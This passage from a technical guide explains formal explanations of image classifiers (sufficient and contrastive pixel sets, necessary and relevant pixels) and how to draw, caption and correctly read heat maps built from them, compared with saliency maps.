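| between 0 and 1 | the pixel is merely relevant | nothing |
| 0 | the pixel is not necessary | whether it is relevant |

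In the earlier run of the listing algorithm, for instance, p3 scored 1 after the first round although it is not necessary, and p2 scored 0 although it is relevant. Listing more AXps makes a score of 1 or 0 more convincing, but only a complete list or a separate test can prove that the pixel is necessary or irrelevant. For a score of 1, that test is the single query described above, so there is little reason to skip it.

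Scores of 0 are difficult to confirm because testing for relevance is much harder than testing for necessity. An uncoloured pixel on a partial map is one that the program has not found in any AXp, but it may still be relevant.

#### Partial lists of CXps

A single CXp settles the status of every pixel in it. If the CXp has only one pixel, that pixel is necessary. If it has two or more, each is merely relevant, because a necessary pixel could change the class alone and would make the others superfluous. A pixel that is in none of the CXps found so far could still be necessary, merely relevant or irrelevant.

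The two kinds of list therefore complement each other, and the listing algorithm produces both. A program can combine them by marking a pixel as merely relevant if it is in one AXp but not another, or if it is in a CXp with more than one pixel.

#### When the verifier is incomplete

If an incomplete verifier or a time-out has left superfluous pixels in the listed sets, a score above 0 no longer proves that a pixel is relevant. The remedy is to count a pixel as relevant only if the program has a counterexample for it from an ordinary deletion run.

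A score below 1 still means a pixel isn't necessary. Every sufficient set contains an AXp and therefore all the necessary pixels, so a single sufficient set that omits a pixel shows that the pixel isn't necessary, even if the set isn't minimal.

### Why many images have no necessary pixel

Wu and colleagues tried intersecting explanations in a supplement to the VeriX paper. They ran VeriX ten times in random pixel orders on a "priority road" sign and on a handwritten "0". After each run, they kept only the pixels that appeared in every explanation so far. No pixels were left after six explanations for the sign and eight for the digit.

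The team presents this as evidence that VeriX needs a sensible pixel order. This also proves that neither image has a necessary pixel at the epsilon they used, since a necessary pixel would have remained in every intersection. The proof holds even if some of the explanations contained superfluous pixels.

The explanations overlapped about as little as random sets of pixels would. If each random set were as large as the average random-order explanation in the earlier comparison, six sets for the sign would have about three pixels in common, and eight sets for the digit would have fewer than one on average. Those average sizes come from other images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the network can reach the same answer from very different parts of the picture.

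The earlier classifier, which returns "yes" when at least half the pixels are white, illustrates when pixels are necessary. The table gives the results for 20 pixels, where any ten white pixels form an AXp.

| White pixels in the image | Number of AXps | FFA of each white pixel | Necessary pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 184,756 | 0.50 | none |
| 12 | 66 | 0.83 | none |
| 11 | 11 | 0.91 | none |
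| 10 | 1 | 1 | all ten white pixels |

An image has necessary pixels only when it is one pixel away from a different class. With even one white pixel to spare, no pixel is necessary, although each white pixel still scores 0.91. Most images that a network classifies confidently are probably further from the boundary than that, particularly when epsilon is small.

Some images have necessary pixels. In the genuine "6" from Ignatiev and Narodytska's test of a fake-digit detector, every pixel that forms a CXp by itself is necessary, including those at the edge of the image. A necessary pixel in an odd place can be a warning that the model relies on something other than the object.

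#### The effect of epsilon

Raising epsilon can add necessary pixels but never remove them, because a change to one pixel that alters the class is still allowed when epsilon is larger. But a pixel can become relevant and then irrelevant again as epsilon grows. In the earlier example, pixels *s* and *t* both start at brightness 1, and the class changes if *s* drops to 0 or if both drop to 0.5.

| Epsilon | CXps | Pixel *s* | Pixel *t* |
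|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | none | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| 0.5 | {*s*, *t*} | merely relevant | merely relevant |
| 1 | {*s*} | necessary | irrelevant |

At an epsilon of 1, *s* can change the class by itself, so *t* is superfluous. A proof that a pixel is irrelevant therefore holds only for the epsilon used. A proof that a pixel is necessary also holds for every larger epsilon.

#### The effect of patches

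A patch is necessary if varying all its pixels together, with the rest of the image fixed, can change the class. *Towards Formal XAI* (2022) calls patches "bundles" and notes that the duality between the two kinds of explanation also holds for them. The one-query test therefore works for patches too.

A patch can be necessary even if none of its pixels is. If p2 and p3 form one patch, blackening it gives a "no", so the patch is necessary. The only AXp is then p1 together with the patch, so p4 becomes irrelevant, although it was relevant before the grouping. Grouping can also put an irrelevant pixel in a relevant patch. If p4 and p5 form a patch, the patch is merely relevant, and a map would colour p5 along with p4.

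Merging a necessary patch with others produces a larger necessary patch, because the larger patch allows all the same changes. If the class can change at all within epsilon, the whole image treated as one patch is necessary. When an MNIST digit has no necessary pixels, one can try 49 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, then 16 patches of 7 × 7, until a necessary patch appears. Trying both sizes takes only 65 queries, although each is harder than a single-pixel query. The map should present the result as evidence about the region, not about each pixel inside it.

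### Showing an empty class on the map

A map that sorts pixels by status should keep an entry for necessary pixels in its legend even when there are none. If the entry is missing, a reader can't tell whether the program found no necessary pixels or never looked for them. The reader may also mistake the brightest pixels for necessary ones, even if their scores are well below 1.

The legend should also state what the program has proved:

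- **No pixel is necessary:** "Necessary: none." This requires a query that rules out each candidate or a group of sufficient sets with no pixel in common.
- **Some queries timed out:** "Necessary: none found, 12 pixels undecided." The undecided pixels need a mark of their own.
- **The list of AXps is incomplete:** "In no explanation found", in place of "irrelevant", for pixels that score 0 and have no other proof of their status.
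- **No pixel is merely relevant:** "Merely relevant: none." With a complete list, this means that the prediction has only one AXp or that the class can't change.
- **The class can't change within epsilon:** "No allowed change alters the class." Every pixel is then irrelevant, and without this note the blank map could look like a failed computation.

Each entry should give the epsilon and, if the map uses patches, the patch size, since either can change which pixels count as necessary or relevant.

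## Drawing the scores as a heat map

Poorly chosen colours can make a pixel that occurs in half the explanations look necessary, or an untested pixel look irrelevant. Most of the choices below have a clear best option for formal scores, which sometimes differs from the default in plotting software.

### A scale that runs in one direction

FFA runs from 0 to 1, so its colours should run in one direction, from dark to light or from light to dark. Many saliency maps have signed scores and need a two-way scale. For example, *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) draws negative scores in blue, zero in black and positive scores in red to yellow. FFA would leave the blue half of that scale unused. Centring a two-way scale on 0.5 instead would show readers a boundary at a value that has no special meaning.

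Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020), in *The misuse of colour in science communication*, recommend colour scales on which equal steps in the data look equal. Rainbow scales have uneven steps, which can distort the data by more than 7% of its range, and their brightest colour, yellow, is neither at an end nor in the middle. Yu and colleagues drew their 2023 maps with plasma, an even scale that runs from deep purple for the lowest scores to bright yellow for the highest.

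About 8% of men and 0.5% of women have some form of colour blindness, usually difficulty in telling red from green. In *Optimizing colormaps with consideration for color vision deficiency*, Nuñez, Anderton and Renslow (2018) designed a blue-to-yellow scale, cividis, that looks nearly the same to these readers as to everyone else. They started from viridis, a popular scale that runs from purple through green to yellow. They recommend keeping both available because viridis has more distinct colours for people with normal vision.

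### How well people read the colours

There is little evidence that a better colour scale leads to better judgements about a model. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) showed 455 people saliency maps in cividis and two blue-to-red scales, and asked them whether the classifier's prediction was correct. They were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. The 78 participants with impaired vision, most of them colour-blind, were less confident than the rest, and this gap in confidence was wider with cividis than with a plain blue-white-red scale.

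The paper's evidence against cividis is weak. Its p-values make sense only if far fewer people took part in the cividis comparison than its table lists. Some of the maps also had both positive and negative scores, which a sequential color scale like cividis shows poorly.

The best scale also depends on the reader's task. *Color Coding of Large Value Ranges Applied to Meteorological Data* (2022) tested color scales on weather data that covered a very large range of values. People who had to read off extreme values were right 10% of the time with viridis and 69% of the time with a rainbow scale. When they only had to compare extremes, they made no errors with viridis. Heat maps are mostly for comparing pixels, so a one-way scale is still the better choice, but any score that matters to the argument should also appear as a number.

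Another option is to divide the scale into a few steps, each with a single colour, so that readers can match colours to the legend. The University of Washington lecture slides *CSE442 Color* recommend quantiles, which put the same number of values in each step. For FFA, equal steps of 0.1 or 0.2 are better, because quantiles depend on the image, so the same colour would represent different scores on different maps.

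### Fixed or stretched

A fixed scale always gives 0 the first colour and 1 the last. A stretched scale gives the last colour to the highest score in the image, whatever that score is. Plotting software often stretches the scale by default, usually at both ends, so that the lowest score also gets the first colour.

The table shows the five-pixel scores in plasma colours. For the stretched rows, each score is divided by the highest one.

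| Scores | p1 | p2 | p3 and p4, each | p5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXps, fixed | 1, yellow | 0.50, pink | 0.50, pink | 0, deep purple |
| AXps, stretched | 1, yellow | 0.50, pink | 0.50, pink | 0, deep purple |
| CXps, fixed | 0.33, magenta | 0.67, orange | 0.33, magenta | 0, deep purple |
| CXps, stretched | 0.50, pink | 1, yellow | 0.50, pink | 0, deep purple |

Stretching doesn't affect the AXp map, because p1 already scores 1. On the CXp map, it turns p2 from orange to yellow. With a complete list and a fixed scale, a yellow pixel on a CXp map occurs in every CXp and so guarantees the class by itself. No pixel in the example can do that, but the stretched map makes p2 look as if it can.

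AXp maps have the same problem when no pixel is necessary. The earlier classifier needs half of its 20 pixels to be white, so each white pixel scores 0.50 if all 20 are white and 1 if only ten are. After stretching, the white pixels are yellow in both maps, although they are necessary only in the second image. A fixed scale also lets readers compare images. Nuñez and colleagues point out that such comparisons are valid only if the images share a scale.

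The low end of the scale also affects how people read a heat map. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked 90 people whether saliency maps matched the object in a photograph, and showed each map with nine settings. For heat maps, the answers depended most on the cut-off below which every pixel got the darkest colour. Participants also seemed to discount dim areas. In the earlier example with 101 AXps, a cut-off of 0.05 would hide the one decisive pixel, which scores 0.01. The scale should therefore start at 0.

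Weighted FFA and Shapley values are so small on a 784-pixel image that a fixed 0-to-1 scale would usually make the map almost uniformly dark. A single maximum for the whole set of images, printed on the colour bar, works better. Yu and colleagues report that FFA and weighted FFA were almost identical in their experiments after rescaling, so a second map for the weighted score may add little.

### Marks for what has been proved

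Even a good scale can't separate 0 from 0.01 or 0.99 from 1 by eye, and those differences can decide whether a pixel is irrelevant or necessary. A score of 0 from a partial list also looks the same as a proved 0. Pixels with a proved status therefore need marks that don't depend on the colour scale:

- **Necessary:** the score's colour with a thin outline.
- **Irrelevant:** flat grey, which does not occur in plasma or viridis.
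- **In no explanation found:** diagonal hatching.

The table shows these marks on the five-pixel row at two stages of the listing run described earlier. At the first stage, the program has found only {p1, p3, p4} and has tested whether each pixel in that set is necessary.

| Pixel | After the first AXp | With the complete list |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | yellow, outlined | yellow, outlined |
| p2 | hatched | pink |
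| p3 and p4 | yellow, no outline | pink |
| p5 | hatched | grey |

Without the marks, p1, p3 and p4 would look equally important at the first stage, and p2 would look as irrelevant as p5.

Outlines and hatching need large pixels, so they are practical for a 28 × 28 digit but not for a photograph. For larger images, a second panel can show each pixel's status in flat colours. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) uses flat colours similarly for MNIST, with coral for high-scoring pixels on the digit and light blue for those on the background. Small gaps between pixels also help if there is room, since touching tiles can change how their colours look, as Crameri and colleagues warn.

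### Colour images and patches

Each pixel in a colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value. The program can treat the pixel as one feature, which it holds or frees as a whole, or treat the three values as separate features. If they are separate, it has to combine their three scores into one colour. Saliency maps usually use the average or the largest absolute value, according to *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022).

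Neither gives the share of explanations that contain the pixel. Suppose a classifier returns "yes" when pixel *b* has red and at least one of these holds: pixel *a* has red, *a* has green, or pixel *c* has red. If the image has all four values, there are three AXps, each made up of *b*'s red and one of the other three.

| How the pixel gets its score | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of its three scores | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
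| Largest of its three scores | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Share of AXps with any of its values | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pixel treated as one feature | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

Averaging gives *b* a score of only 0.33, although the class can't be guaranteed without *b*. The third method avoids this problem but ranks *a* above *c* only because two of *a*'s values are interchangeable. For a map with one colour per pixel, treating each pixel as one feature works best and leaves a third as many features to test. Treating a pixel's three colour values as separate features makes sense when the question is about colour itself, and the results should then appear as three maps.

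A patch's score has to come from explanations computed with that patch as a unit. Averaging the scores of its pixels, as Gevaert and colleagues do for segments in saliency maps, can give a different result. In the five-pixel example, the patch made of p2 and p3 is necessary and scores 1, but its pixels average only 0.50. The map should fill the patch with one flat colour, since the program has no separate scores for the pixels inside.

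### Beside the image or on top of it

Laying the map over the image shows where each score belongs, but it also mixes their colours. Suppose a half-transparent grey map lies over an MNIST digit, and brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A pixel on the white stroke that scores 0.2 then has a brightness of 0.6, so it looks brighter than a more important pixel on the black background, which scores 0.9 but has a brightness of 0.45. The stroke also shows through the map, so even scattered scores will seem to follow the shape of the digit.

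The overlay code in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) has a similar effect, because it adds a rainbow-coloured map to the photograph and divides the result by its highest value. A score drawn in pure red can come out pink on a white area and dark red on a black one, and neither colour matches the colour bar.

Putting the image and the map side by side at the same size is safer, as Zhao and colleagues did in their experiment. An outline of the object can go on top of the map if readers need help finding their place. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) includes code that finds the edges in the image and draws only those over the scores. Its images are just 32 pixels wide, so the edges still cover many scores. A thin line along the borders between pixels would cover fewer.

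### Why smoothing breaks the link to the proof

Formal maps of handwritten digits are often scattered. Blurring them into smoother regions replaces each score with an average over nearby pixels, so a pixel's score is no longer the share of explanations that contain it. The table shows the effect of averaging each score in the five-pixel row with its immediate neighbours.

| | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | p5 |
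|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After blurring | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

p1 no longer looks necessary, and p5 seems to matter although it has no effect on the answer. p2, p3 and p4 had equal scores and now have three different ones.

Smoothing can also happen by accident. Many programs blend neighbouring pixels when they enlarge a small image, and JPEG compression can smear colours across sharp edges. Nearest-neighbour scaling by a whole number avoids the blending because it copies each pixel unchanged, and saving the map in a lossless format such as PNG avoids the smearing. If the map is still too scattered to read, the remedy is to compute new explanations with patches.

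### What the caption must say

Readers need the captions to interpret the two main sets of published maps. Yu and colleagues print their estimated maps of full-size MNIST digits and chest X-rays in a row, labelled with the time spent listing AXps, from ten seconds to two hours, so readers can see the estimates stabilize. When the task was to tell 1 from 3, the scores differed from those in the two-hour map by an average of 0.012 per pixel after ten seconds and 0.003 after an hour. But the two-hour map is also an estimate, and none of the labels includes the number of AXps counted.

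The caption to Izza and Marques-Silva's 2024 maps describes the explanations as contrastive but doesn't give epsilon, the number of CXps or the colour scale. A reader who sees only the figure could easily assume it covers every CXp, although the program stopped at 100 per image.

The table lists what a caption should include, with invented entries for a partial map of an MNIST digit.

| Fact | Example |
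|---|---|
| Model | convolutional network, version 2 |
| Predicted class | "3" (the correct label is "5") |
| Allowed changes | each free pixel by up to 5% of full brightness |
| Explanations counted | AXps |
| Number listed | 1,200 |
| Complete list? | no, stopped after two hours |
| Time-outs | 14 while shrinking sets, 3 while testing candidates |

If the map uses patches, the caption also needs the patch size. The colour bar should show the name of the score and the values at both ends.

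The two kinds of time-out need separate counts because a time-out while the program shrinks a set can make some scores too high, and one during a candidate test means the list may be incomplete.

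## What the map can be wrongly taken to say

A heat map can mislead readers even when its scores are exact, its scale is fixed and its caption is complete. One number per pixel leaves out most of what a list of explanations contains, and readers tend to guess the rest. Six wrong guesses are easy to make, and each has a check that exposes it.

### "The bright pixels are enough"

The brightest area of a map may not be an explanation. Suppose a classifier takes a row of five pixels and returns "yes" when pixels 1 and 2 are white, or 1 and 3, or 4 and 5. The all-white row then has the AXps {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {4, 5}. Pixel 1 scores 2/3 and the others score 1/3, so only pixel 1 is above one half. But pixel 1 alone is not sufficient for a "yes", because blackening pixels 2, 3 and 4 changes the output to "no".

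Lowering the cut-off doesn't help much here, because the next step down includes all five pixels at once. A dim pixel can also be sufficient by itself, like the one that scored 0.01 in the example with 101 AXps.

The check takes one verifier query. The program fixes the pixels above the cut-off, lets the rest vary within the allowed changes, and uses the verifier to test whether the class can change. As Marques-Silva notes, adding pixels to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, so if a cut-off works, every lower one does too. A binary search can therefore find the highest cut-off that works in about ten queries for 784 pixels, and the map can mark it on the colour bar.

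Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* that a cut-off of 0 always works, because the pixels scoring above 0 together form a sufficient set. That set is usually larger than necessary. For networks that distinguish a handwritten 0 from an 8, it averaged 43 pixels, compared with 29 for a single AXp.

Showing a mask of one AXp beside the map is safer than applying any cut-off. The deletion procedure can test the dimmest pixels first, so that bright ones tend to stay in the explanation. In the example, however, pixels 2 to 5 tie, and if the program breaks the tie from left to right, it returns {4, 5}, which leaves out the brightest pixel on the map.

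The same mistake occurs with prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with parts of training images and explain a prediction by the best matches. In an example from *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, a network classifies a bird as a royal penguin by 115 points to 47, and the best match is a royal penguin's beak. Another image could match that beak equally well but match two emperor penguin prototypes more strongly than the first image does, and the network would then classify it as an emperor penguin by 137 points to 115.

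### "Pixels of the same colour work together"

The scores don't show which pixels occur in the same explanation, so two neighbouring pixels with equal scores may not occur together in any explanation. The table compares two classifiers on an all-white row of four pixels.

| | AXps {1, 2} and {3, 4} | AXps {1, 3} and {2, 4} |
|---|---|---|
| FFA of each pixel | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| FFA over CXps | 1/2 | 1/2 |
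| Shapley value | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Holding 1 and 2 white | always "yes" | can become "no" |

Every score in the table gives the two classifiers the same map, although pixels 1 and 2 guarantee the class in only one of them. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) similarly argues that feature scores in general cannot easily capture interactions, such as two features cancelling each other out.

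The program can show which pixels appear in AXps with a given pixel by redrawing the map using only the AXps that contain that pixel. With pixel 1 selected, pixel 2 scores 1 in the first classifier and 0 in the second. This method suits an interactive viewer better than a printed page, since an image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs.

Pairs don't settle everything either. Consider these two lists of AXps:

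- {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6}
- {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {2, 3, 6} and {4, 5, 6}

Both lists contain the same twelve pairs, once each, so the two redrawn maps are identical whichever pixel the reader selects. But the lists have no AXp in common. Anyone who needs to know which groups are sufficient has to look at the AXps, so the list is worth publishing as a data file with the map.

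### "Bright means that the object is there"

A bright pixel may be part of the background, as in VeriX's explanation of the handwritten "2". Wu and colleagues found something similar in a network that uses a camera picture to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. As expected, the explanations cover the painted lines, but some also cover an area at the bottom middle of the picture. The team interprets this to mean that the network has to register both where the centreline is and where it isn't. That goes slightly beyond the proof, because epsilon was 5% and the free pixels could never become bright enough to form a new painted line.

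Wang and colleagues show the difference between presence and absence by drawing the chosen pixels in their original black or white and everything else in grey. In their explanations for a model that distinguishes 3s from 5s, some white pixels trace the digit, and some black ones lie where the other digit would have a stroke. A heat map can show this difference with two panels, one for pixels that are light in the image and one for those that are dark. For a photograph, where "dark" doesn't mean "empty", it is better to print a few counterexamples and see what changed.

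Another response is to build explanations from units larger than pixels. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) defines both kinds of explanation over visual concepts, and *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the guarantees for prototype networks to more designs. Readers can misinterpret the names of these units, just as they can misinterpret bright pixels. In the penguin example, labels such as "royal beak" are only reading aids, which the network neither receives nor produces. The proof concerns a pattern of numbers inside the network, and someone still has to establish that the pattern represents a beak.

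### "The proof is about real images"

When free pixels can take any value, the guarantee holds for every real image that matches the held pixels exactly. But it also has to hold for images that look like static, which makes the explanations longer. The problem is worse for contrastive explanations, because the image that changes the class may be one that could never occur.

Other kinds of explanation can be misread too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes an attack on LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that score features by altering the input and observing the output. The altered inputs are often unrealistic, so a model can discriminate on real data but behave well on the altered inputs, which makes its explanation look harmless.

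Researchers have proposed three remedies for formal explanations.

#### Keeping the changes small

Wu and colleagues suggest that a suitable epsilon can keep the counterexamples realistic. That seems optimistic, since even a small epsilon lets each pixel change independently of its neighbours, which looks like faint static. A small epsilon also excludes most realistic variation. With an epsilon of 5%, the proof doesn't cover images in which the digit has a thicker stroke or sits one pixel to the left.

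One can test what happens outside that range by pasting the held pixels onto other images from the dataset and running the classifier. If the class often changes, the proof is still correct, but the caption shouldn't suggest that those pixels determine the class in general.

#### Constraints on the inputs

A program can also leave out impossible images directly. In the running example, the classifier returns "yes" when p1 is white and either p2 is white or both p3 and p4 are. Suppose p3 and p4 always have the same colour in real images because they lie on one stroke.

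| | All 32 images | Only images where p3 and p4 match |
|---|---|---|
| AXps | {p1, p2}, {p1, p3, p4} | {p1, p2}, {p1, p3}, {p1, p4} |
| CXps | {p1}, {p2, p3}, {p2, p4} | {p1}, {p2, p3, p4} |
| FFA of p2, p3 and p4 | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |

Holding p3 white now makes p4 white as well, so one AXp gets shorter. The CXps {p2, p3} and {p2, p4} disappear, because they relied on images in which p3 and p4 differ.

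Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, prove that every AXp computed without constraints contains one computed with them. Their work also shows that the verifier must ignore impossible images, because counting them as members of another class can enlarge AXps instead of shrinking them. In the example, that mistake would leave {p1, p3, p4} as the only AXp, since any smaller set would allow p3 and p4 to differ.

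In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues prove that constraints can only make CXps longer, the reverse of their effect on AXps. They extracted the constraints automatically from training data, as rules like "if the relationship is husband, the person is married". On census records classified by a neural network, these rules shrank the smallest AXps from 7.5 features to 3.0 on average and lengthened the smallest CXps from 1.4 to 2.2.

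Those experiments used tables of data. The method is harder to apply to images because few exact rules hold between pixels, and if a rule has exceptions, so does the guarantee. Yu and colleagues partly address this by listing the rules each explanation relied on, so that a reader can reject the doubtful ones.

Constraints can also distort a count of explanations. Suppose a classifier uses only one of 21 pixels, and in real images this pixel is white exactly when at least ten of the other 20 are. For an all-white image, any ten of the other pixels form an AXp, because if those ten are white, the decisive pixel must be too. There are 184,756 such AXps, and only one AXp contains the decisive pixel. The only pixel the classifier uses therefore has an FFA of about 0.000005, while each of the others has an FFA of about 0.5. This is a version of an example in *Abductive explanations of classifiers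 under constraints*.

The paper's solution is to drop an AXp if another one covers all the same possible images and more. Here that leaves only the decisive pixel, which then scores 1. If two AXps cover exactly the same images, as {p1, p3} and {p1, p4} do in the table, one version of the method keeps just one of them. A heat map based on that version would colour either p3 or p4 but not both, although they are interchangeable.

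#### Probabilistic explanations

The third remedy is to accept a small chance that the class changes. The definition in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) requires the class to stay the same with at least a given probability when the pixels in a set X are held fixed and the others are drawn from a chosen distribution. If the required probability is 1, this is the ordinary definition of a sufficient set.

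Izza and colleagues give every way of filling in the free pixels the same weight. For a threshold *T*, the condition is

$$\frac{|\{x \in F : x \text{ agrees with } v \text{ on } X \text{ and } \kappa(x) = c\}|}{|\{x \in F : x \text{ agrees with } v \text{ on } X\}|} \ge T$$

In the running example, eight images have p1 and p3 white, and six of them get a "yes". The set {p1, p3} therefore passes at a threshold of 75%, although it isn't sufficient.

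The team tested the idea on MNIST digits reduced to pure black and white. They used a separate network for each pair of digits and a threshold of 99%. The networks were binarised, meaning their weights and internal signals take only two values. The table gives averages for four of the seven pairs, with 100 tests each.

| Digits | AXp | 99% explanation | Time for the 99% explanation | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
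| 0 or 8 | 28.8 pixels | 10.1 pixels | 345 s | 11 |
| 1 or 6 | 25.6 pixels | 9.0 pixels | 126 s | 0 |
| 2 or 6 | 18.6 pixels | 12.0 pixels | 28 s | 0 |
| 4 or 9 | 26.1 pixels | 9.8 pixels | 88 s | 0 |

The shorter explanations took much longer to compute than an ordinary AXp, which took about half a second. They are much easier to understand, but they don't make the guarantee more realistic. If ten pixels are fixed in a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, the number of images in the 1% of exceptions can be 231 digits long, and those images could include every "8" that anyone has ever written.

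Wang and colleagues make the samples realistic by learning a distribution from the digits and drawing the free pixels from it. For their 3-or-5 model, ten-pixel explanations kept the class the same in about 99% of samples, and 20-pixel explanations did so in 100%, after rounding. The chosen pixels were mostly in the upper part of the image, which makes sense because a 3 and a 5 have similar lower halves.

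Computing this probability exactly is usually too hard, so the method maximises the model's average output instead. The average also gives a lower limit on the probability. If *E* is the average output with the chosen pixels held, *U* is the highest output still possible, and the model returns the predicted class from an output of *t* upwards, then

$$\Pr(\text{same class}) > \frac{E - t}{U - t}$$

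With an average of 0.95, a maximum of 1 and a cut-off of 0.5, the class stays the same with a probability above 90%. But this result is only as accurate as the learned distribution, which can be wrong about unusual images.

The choice of distribution can greatly change how often the classifier gives a "yes". If p2 and p4 are each black in 90% of real images, independently of the other pixels, then holding p1 and p3 white gives a "yes" 19% of the time, compared with 75% when all images count equally.

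Probabilistic sets also lack some properties that earlier steps in making the map rely on. Adding a pixel to the set can lower the probability that the classifier gives the same answer. For example, suppose a classifier returns "yes" when pixel *a* is black or pixel *b* is white, and both are white in the image. If no pixel is fixed, three of the four possible images get a "yes". If *a* is fixed at white, only one of the two possible images does. Adding *a* to the empty set therefore takes it from above a 70% threshold to below it.

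Izza and colleagues' deletion procedure makes one pass through the pixels, which is not always enough in such cases. If it tests *b* first, it holds *b*, then frees *a* and returns {*b*}, although a second pass would free *b* too.

A 99% explanation can omit a necessary pixel. If only one of a pixel's 256 brightness levels changes the class, letting that pixel vary keeps the class the same in 99.6% of the images. A map built from probabilistic sets therefore can't use the rule that a necessary pixel scores 1, and its caption has to give both the threshold and the distribution.

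### "The score shows how far a pixel can move"

A high score doesn't mean that the classifier is sensitive to small changes in the pixel. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, both pixels of an image are at 1, and the classifier returns "yes" when the first is at least 0.95 and the second at least 0.05. If free pixels can take any value, both are necessary and score 1. Yet the first can drop by only 0.05 without changing the answer, while the second can drop by 0.95.

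A program can measure this tolerance separately for each pixel by fixing all the others and searching for the largest epsilon at which the class is stable. This takes about eight queries for a pixel with 256 levels. The separate tolerances can't be combined across pixels. If a classifier returns "yes" when the brightness of *a* plus that of *b* is at least 1, and both start at 1, either pixel can fall to 0 by itself without changing the class. If both fall, their drops can't total more than 1.

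An ordinary explanation can't express that relationship, because it either fixes a pixel at one value or lets it vary freely. Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, use a formula φ instead. The only requirement is that every image satisfying it has the predicted class:

$$\forall x \in F:\ \varphi(x) \rightarrow \kappa(x) = c$$

In the two-pixel example, all possible pairs of brightness values form a square. The AXp {*a*} fixes *a* at 1, so it covers only one edge of the square, which has no area. An explanation that gives each pixel its own interval, such as "both at least 0.5", covers at most a quarter of the square. The formula *a* + *b* ≥ 1 covers half the square, which is the whole region where the answer is "yes".

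To find such a formula, the method starts with two statements that contradict each other, that the pixels have their original values and that the network returns a different class. A solver proves the contradiction and extracts a Craig interpolant from the proof. This is a formula about the pixels that follows from the first statement and contradicts the second, so the original image satisfies it, and the network gives every image that satisfies it the same class as the original. The method needs one solver call, whereas VeriX needs one for each pixel.

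Producing a formula took about ten seconds per image for an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons. The formulas were hard to read because they typically contained 209 inequalities, and one variant of the method produced more than 67,000. Attempts to simplify them ran out of time, except with a variant whose formulas covered nothing beyond the original image.

Labbaf and colleagues report that such high-dimensional regions were difficult to display. They draw two features at a time, either as a slice with all the others fixed or as a projection. A projection can make the region look larger than it is. Neither kind of drawing gives a number for each pixel, so a space explanation can't replace the heat map, but it can supplement one by showing how two particular pixels or patches trade off against each other.

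### "A sensible map means a correct answer"

An AXp explains the class that the classifier returned, whether or not that class is correct. When a prediction is wrong, the proof guarantees that the network returns the same wrong class on every allowed image that shares the held pixels.

Wang and colleagues show two misclassified digits whose explanations make the mistake easy to anticipate, because the chosen pixels alone suggest the wrong digit. A reader who sees only the map would find such an explanation reasonable, so the caption should give the correct label, when known, next to the predicted one.

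When a classifier is known to have mislabeled an image, a contrastive explanation aimed at the correct class is often more useful than the original map, because it shows pixels whose change would correct the label. That change may still be unrealistic, so the altered image should appear with the explanation.

A suspicious map should be checked against more images before anyone draws conclusions about the model. For the fake-digit detector with its coloured edge pixels, one could set the edges of all the test images to black and measure the accuracy again. A large drop would confirm that the detector depends on the edges. If accuracy stayed the same, the edge pixels could still be necessary for that one "6", but one could infer little from them about how the detector performs on other digits.

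## How these maps compare with saliency maps

Saliency maps are the usual way to show which parts of an image influenced a classifier. Like formal heat maps, they give each pixel a number and show it as a colour, so the two kinds of map can look alike even though they measure different things. The numbers in a saliency map come from gradients, sampling or hiding parts of the image, and no proof supports them.

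### What each method measures

The simplest saliency map shows the gradient for each pixel, which is how fast the score of the predicted class changes when that pixel changes very slightly. The map describes only the effect of tiny changes to the image being explained.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image, often all black, and moves in small steps to the real one. It adds up each pixel's effect on the score along the way, so the map shows how much each pixel contributed to the rise in score from the baseline.

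Grad-CAM builds its heat map from the last convolutional layer of a network, which produces a stack of coarse maps, each showing where the network found a certain pattern. It uses the gradient to weight these maps by their effect on the class score, adds them up and enlarges the result to fit the image. The bright regions show roughly where the patterns that raise the score are.

LIME divides the image into segments, hides random combinations of them and records the network's score each time. It then fits a linear formula to the scores. A segment's weight in this formula estimates how much showing that segment raises the score in images similar to this one.

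SHAP computes Shapley values from the model's average output. Huang and colleagues give the value of a set *S* of held pixels as

$$u(S) = \mathbf{E}\big[\kappa(x) \mid x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big]$$

where a "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0, and the average runs over the ways of filling in the other pixels. A positive score means that holding the pixel raises the output on average, and a negative score means that it lowers it. The scores add up to the difference between the output for this image and the average output.

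The table shows four of these methods applied to the all-white row of five pixels. The classifier returns "yes" when p1 is white and either p2 is white or both p3 and p4 are.

| Method | p1 | p2 | p3 and p4, each | p5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, from black | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0 |
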